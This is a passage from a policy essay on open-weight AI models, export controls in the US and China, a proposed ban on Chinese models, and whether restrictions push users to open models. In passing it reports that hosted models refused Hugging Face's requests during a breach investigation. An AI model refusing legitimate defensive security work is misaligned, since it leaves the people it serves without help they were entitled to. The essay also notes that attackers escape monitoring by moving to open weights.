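The sharpest disagreement with the letter is about defence. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The letter's claim is more plausible in software, where one company can send a repair to all its users. Amodei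 wants tests to decide the question, but tests before release can more easily measure how much a model helps an attacker than how fast hospitals would respond.

Applying the same test to open and closed models would also be less neutral than it sounds. Testers can count the filters a developer controls as protection for a hosted model, but they have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards from a downloadable one, so two equally capable models could get different results. This difference is justified if the aim is to prevent misuse, but the test would close some models that are now open, and supporters of open weights have reason to regard it as more than a formality. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and warns that penalising them at home would leave other countries to lead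 in open models.

Both sides would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs an open model, and would lose customers in China under Amodei's first measure. Anthropic sells hosted access to its models and competes with cheap open ones. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to claims that outsiders can test.

### Whether a ban could work

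American export law mostly does not restrict published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted every model that anyone could download and pass on. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the benefits of publishing open models "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

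A ban on Chinese models would need a different legal basis from export rules, because it would restrict what American companies may bring in and use, not what leaves the country. The government would also have to recognise the models, which is hard because anyone can rename a downloaded model, train it further or merge it with another. A company may not know that a tool it bought contains a Chinese model. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like and whether a government could implement it. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large cloud companies are one possible place to enforce a rule, because K3 is too big for most people's own machines.

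If the government did find a way to impose the proposed ban, the companies that obeyed would be those with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and many of them are defenders. Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, is based in New York, so the ban would have denied it this tool unless the rules made an exception. The intruder would have been no worse off. A ban of this kind would leave most of the misuse of open weights in place and remove part of the defence, so it could well be worse than either full openness or full control.

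A ban might do better on other measures, such as reducing American dependence on Chinese technology or keeping hidden faults in a Chinese model out of sensitive systems. Rules covering only those systems would bring much of this benefit with less harm to defenders.

Civil-liberties writers object for a different reason. Alex Gladstein argues that dissidents and journalists need models outside any operator's reach, and that argument applies to Chinese weights too, even if Beijing disapproves of the users. But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights, and that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

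### What China lets its companies publish

Beijing has not settled its position. On July 7 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss limits on exports of advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials might make stealing or leaking Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for AI start-ups. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a dilemma between spreading Chinese models around the world and containing the newest models' cyberattack capabilities.

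Ten days later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster points out, against those who thought this settled the matter, that the next of Xi's four views on AI was about risk, security and control. Because the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, Webster infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Cheung and Wang expected a tiered system, in which companies would publish basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

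On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The list would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI, according to a ministry spokesperson in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The effect on a company would depend on how it supplies the model. The table combines the spokesperson's answers with those in Yicai's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026).

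| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through an API, website or app | no export control |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | no export control |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs it on other servers abroad | export, with an ordinary licence |
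| Publishes it as open source | export, with an automatic licence available |
| Has already published it | no export control |

In June the US government treated the use of a hosted model as an export, while the Chinese government would leave hosted access unrestricted and control the transfer of the technology. The Chinese approach fits the technical facts better because a transfer of weights is permanent.

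The treatment of open source undoes part of this advantage. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one known foreign customer. Publishing the model for everyone, including that customer, is irreversible, yet the company would get approval for it almost as soon as it filed. A company in a hurry might publish just to avoid the wait. The American rule of January 2025, also a partial control, had the same defect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that it controlled advanced weights trained on American-controlled hardware unless the developer published them, which gave countries with limited access to American chips a reason to favour open models.

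The automatic licence would still give the ministry notice of a release, and officials could use the outright ban on malicious-code technology to stop a model they considered too dangerous. The ban's effect depends largely on whether they apply it to general models that can also write malware. The limit of 2 trillion weights is a rough guide to danger, because smaller models can be dangerous too. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is much smaller than K3, turned a known browser flaw into a working attack for about $20. K3 exceeds the limit but is exempt because it is already public.

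*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. "Potential" is the right word, since AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Public consultation ran until November 15. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies have to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand until the final list takes effect. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

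Registration has not stopped open releases so far. On October 22, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available to download while the rules were pending (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

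### Do restrictions push users towards open models?

If a government or company restricts one model, its users may move to another with fewer safeguards. In *Model Panic*, the free-market think tank R Street asks whether any such restriction controls the capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

The Fable 5 order is the best available test. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that permits almost any use, and advertised it as a model without borders that companies could run on their own machines. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. According to Lawfare, none of this was a coincidence.

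The timing and the advertising are well documented, but the order can't explain why the models existed, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train. The order may have influenced when these organisations announced their models and how they described them. The advertisements show only that sellers expected customers to care about being cut off, not how many customers left. Hugging Face is a documented case of a user moving to an open model, but it switched to GLM-5.2 for only one investigation, because hosted models had refused its requests.

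Other users may have switched to OpenAI or Google and so stayed with a closed model. Measuring how much the order increased the use of open models would require usage records from before and after June 12 for Anthropic's customers and for comparable customers of other closed companies. Suppose, as an invented example, that open models' share of the work rose from 20 to 32 percent among Anthropic's customers and from 20 to 28 percent among the others. The order would then explain about 4 points of the 12-point rise, and the general growth of open models the other 8. No such comparison is public. The order also lasted less than three weeks, so its larger effect may be on later contracts, since companies have now seen that a government can cut off their access overnight.

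A bank that moves its customer service to an open model such as GLM-5.2 becomes harder to cut off and adds little to misuse, but an attacker who makes the same move escapes monitoring. For users who lost Fable 5, the mixed regime was better than full control would have been under the same order, because they could fall back on open models. It was worse than full openness, under which nobody could have cut them off. The mixed regime could only be the worst of the three because of misuse, and showing that would require evidence that attackers moved to open models and did more harm with them than they would have done if Fable 5's weights had been available to both attackers and defenders.

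### Do chip controls encourage open releases abroad?

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and running the current one for customers. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware. Even compressed to four bits each, K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding one copy would require 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, those would cost about $450,000, not including servers and power.

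Webster lists this shortage among the reasons for open release, and Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to it. They add that a public model gives Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan published in July, fits this account closely. It has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Huawei and two other chipmakers immediately confirmed that their hardware could run it, according to China Economic Review's *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026).

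However, the Chinese companies also have motives unrelated to chip controls. DeepSeek's success showed start-ups that an open release attracts investors, talent and attention. The official phrase "open source and openness" appears in a national AI plan from 2017, five years before the controls. Mistral in France also publishes weights, although French companies can buy American chips, and Meta published Llama's weights when it was behind. Being behind may be enough to explain open release, as the model of followers in an AI race predicts.

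In January 2026 the United States moved from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review of export licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the newsletter AI Central. If scarcity were the main reason Chinese companies publish weights, they should have become more closed as chips became easier to get. They kept publishing, but this is weak evidence against the scarcity account, because case-by-case review didn't guarantee them chips and Beijing had already committed money to domestic ones. A better test would compare several companies with similar market positions but different supplies of chips, to see whether those with more chips kept more of their models closed.

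Amodei expects chip controls to reduce the danger from open models, since a company without enough chips can't train a very powerful model to publish. But controls could also encourage companies to publish their models by keeping them behind their competitors. Without controls, Chinese companies might have caught up with American ones and kept their best models closed, as most leading American companies do. With controls that nobody could evade, they might have had little worth publishing. Controls that they could partly evade could leave them strong enough to build dangerous models but far enough behind to publish them. Judged only by misuse of downloadable models, partial control of chips would then be worse than either no control or complete control.

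This is an inference, and its weakest part is the assumption that Chinese companies would close their models once they caught up. Moonshot published K3 after the model had topped a leaderboard. But topping one leaderboard doesn't mean leading overall, and the officials who met AI companies in July were considering restricting the most advanced models. Even if the inference is correct, it doesn't settle whether export controls are worthwhile. Amodei supports them mainly to limit the military power of authoritarian states, and for that purpose it hardly matters which companies publish their models. Just Security takes the middle position that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine which country leads.

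### Do open followers make the leaders race?

Chinese developers are certainly hurrying to catch up. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes developers moving to ever larger models, helped by lower costs and eager investors. But Mythos is a closed American model, and Chinese companies knew what it could do without having its weights, so they could have reacted the same way even if no company anywhere published a model.

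Open followers may also make the leaders go faster. This is plausible because cheap open models threaten the leaders' prices and leave them only the newest capabilities to charge extra for. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. A company under that pressure might shorten its safety tests to release sooner.

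The same pressure could also slow the leaders down. Lower prices leave less money for training, and if rivals can copy much of a new model's ability through distillation within months, the leaders gain less from spending heavily to be first. The leaders' behaviour in 2026 does not clearly fit either account. In August, weeks after K3 came out, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic had no plans to release its stronger Model 2. Both companies could still have been racing internally, where outsiders can't measure their speed.

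Researchers could test whether open-weight releases put extra pressure on leading companies to shorten pre-release testing by comparing how much each company's testing time fell after a strong open-weight release and after an equally strong closed one. If it fell equally, competition would be the cause and openness would add nothing. Companies do not publish testing times in a form that allows this comparison, and only a few releases have been as strong as K3.

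Even a clear result would leave full openness and full control untested. If every company kept its weights private, American and Chinese developers would still compete, and each government would know less about the other side's models. If everyone published everything, the reward for being first might disappear, as it does in Gan's model, but no leading company has tried this. Governments can also reduce competitive pressure directly, through agreements that don't depend on whether their countries' models are open. According to AsiaOne, the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.
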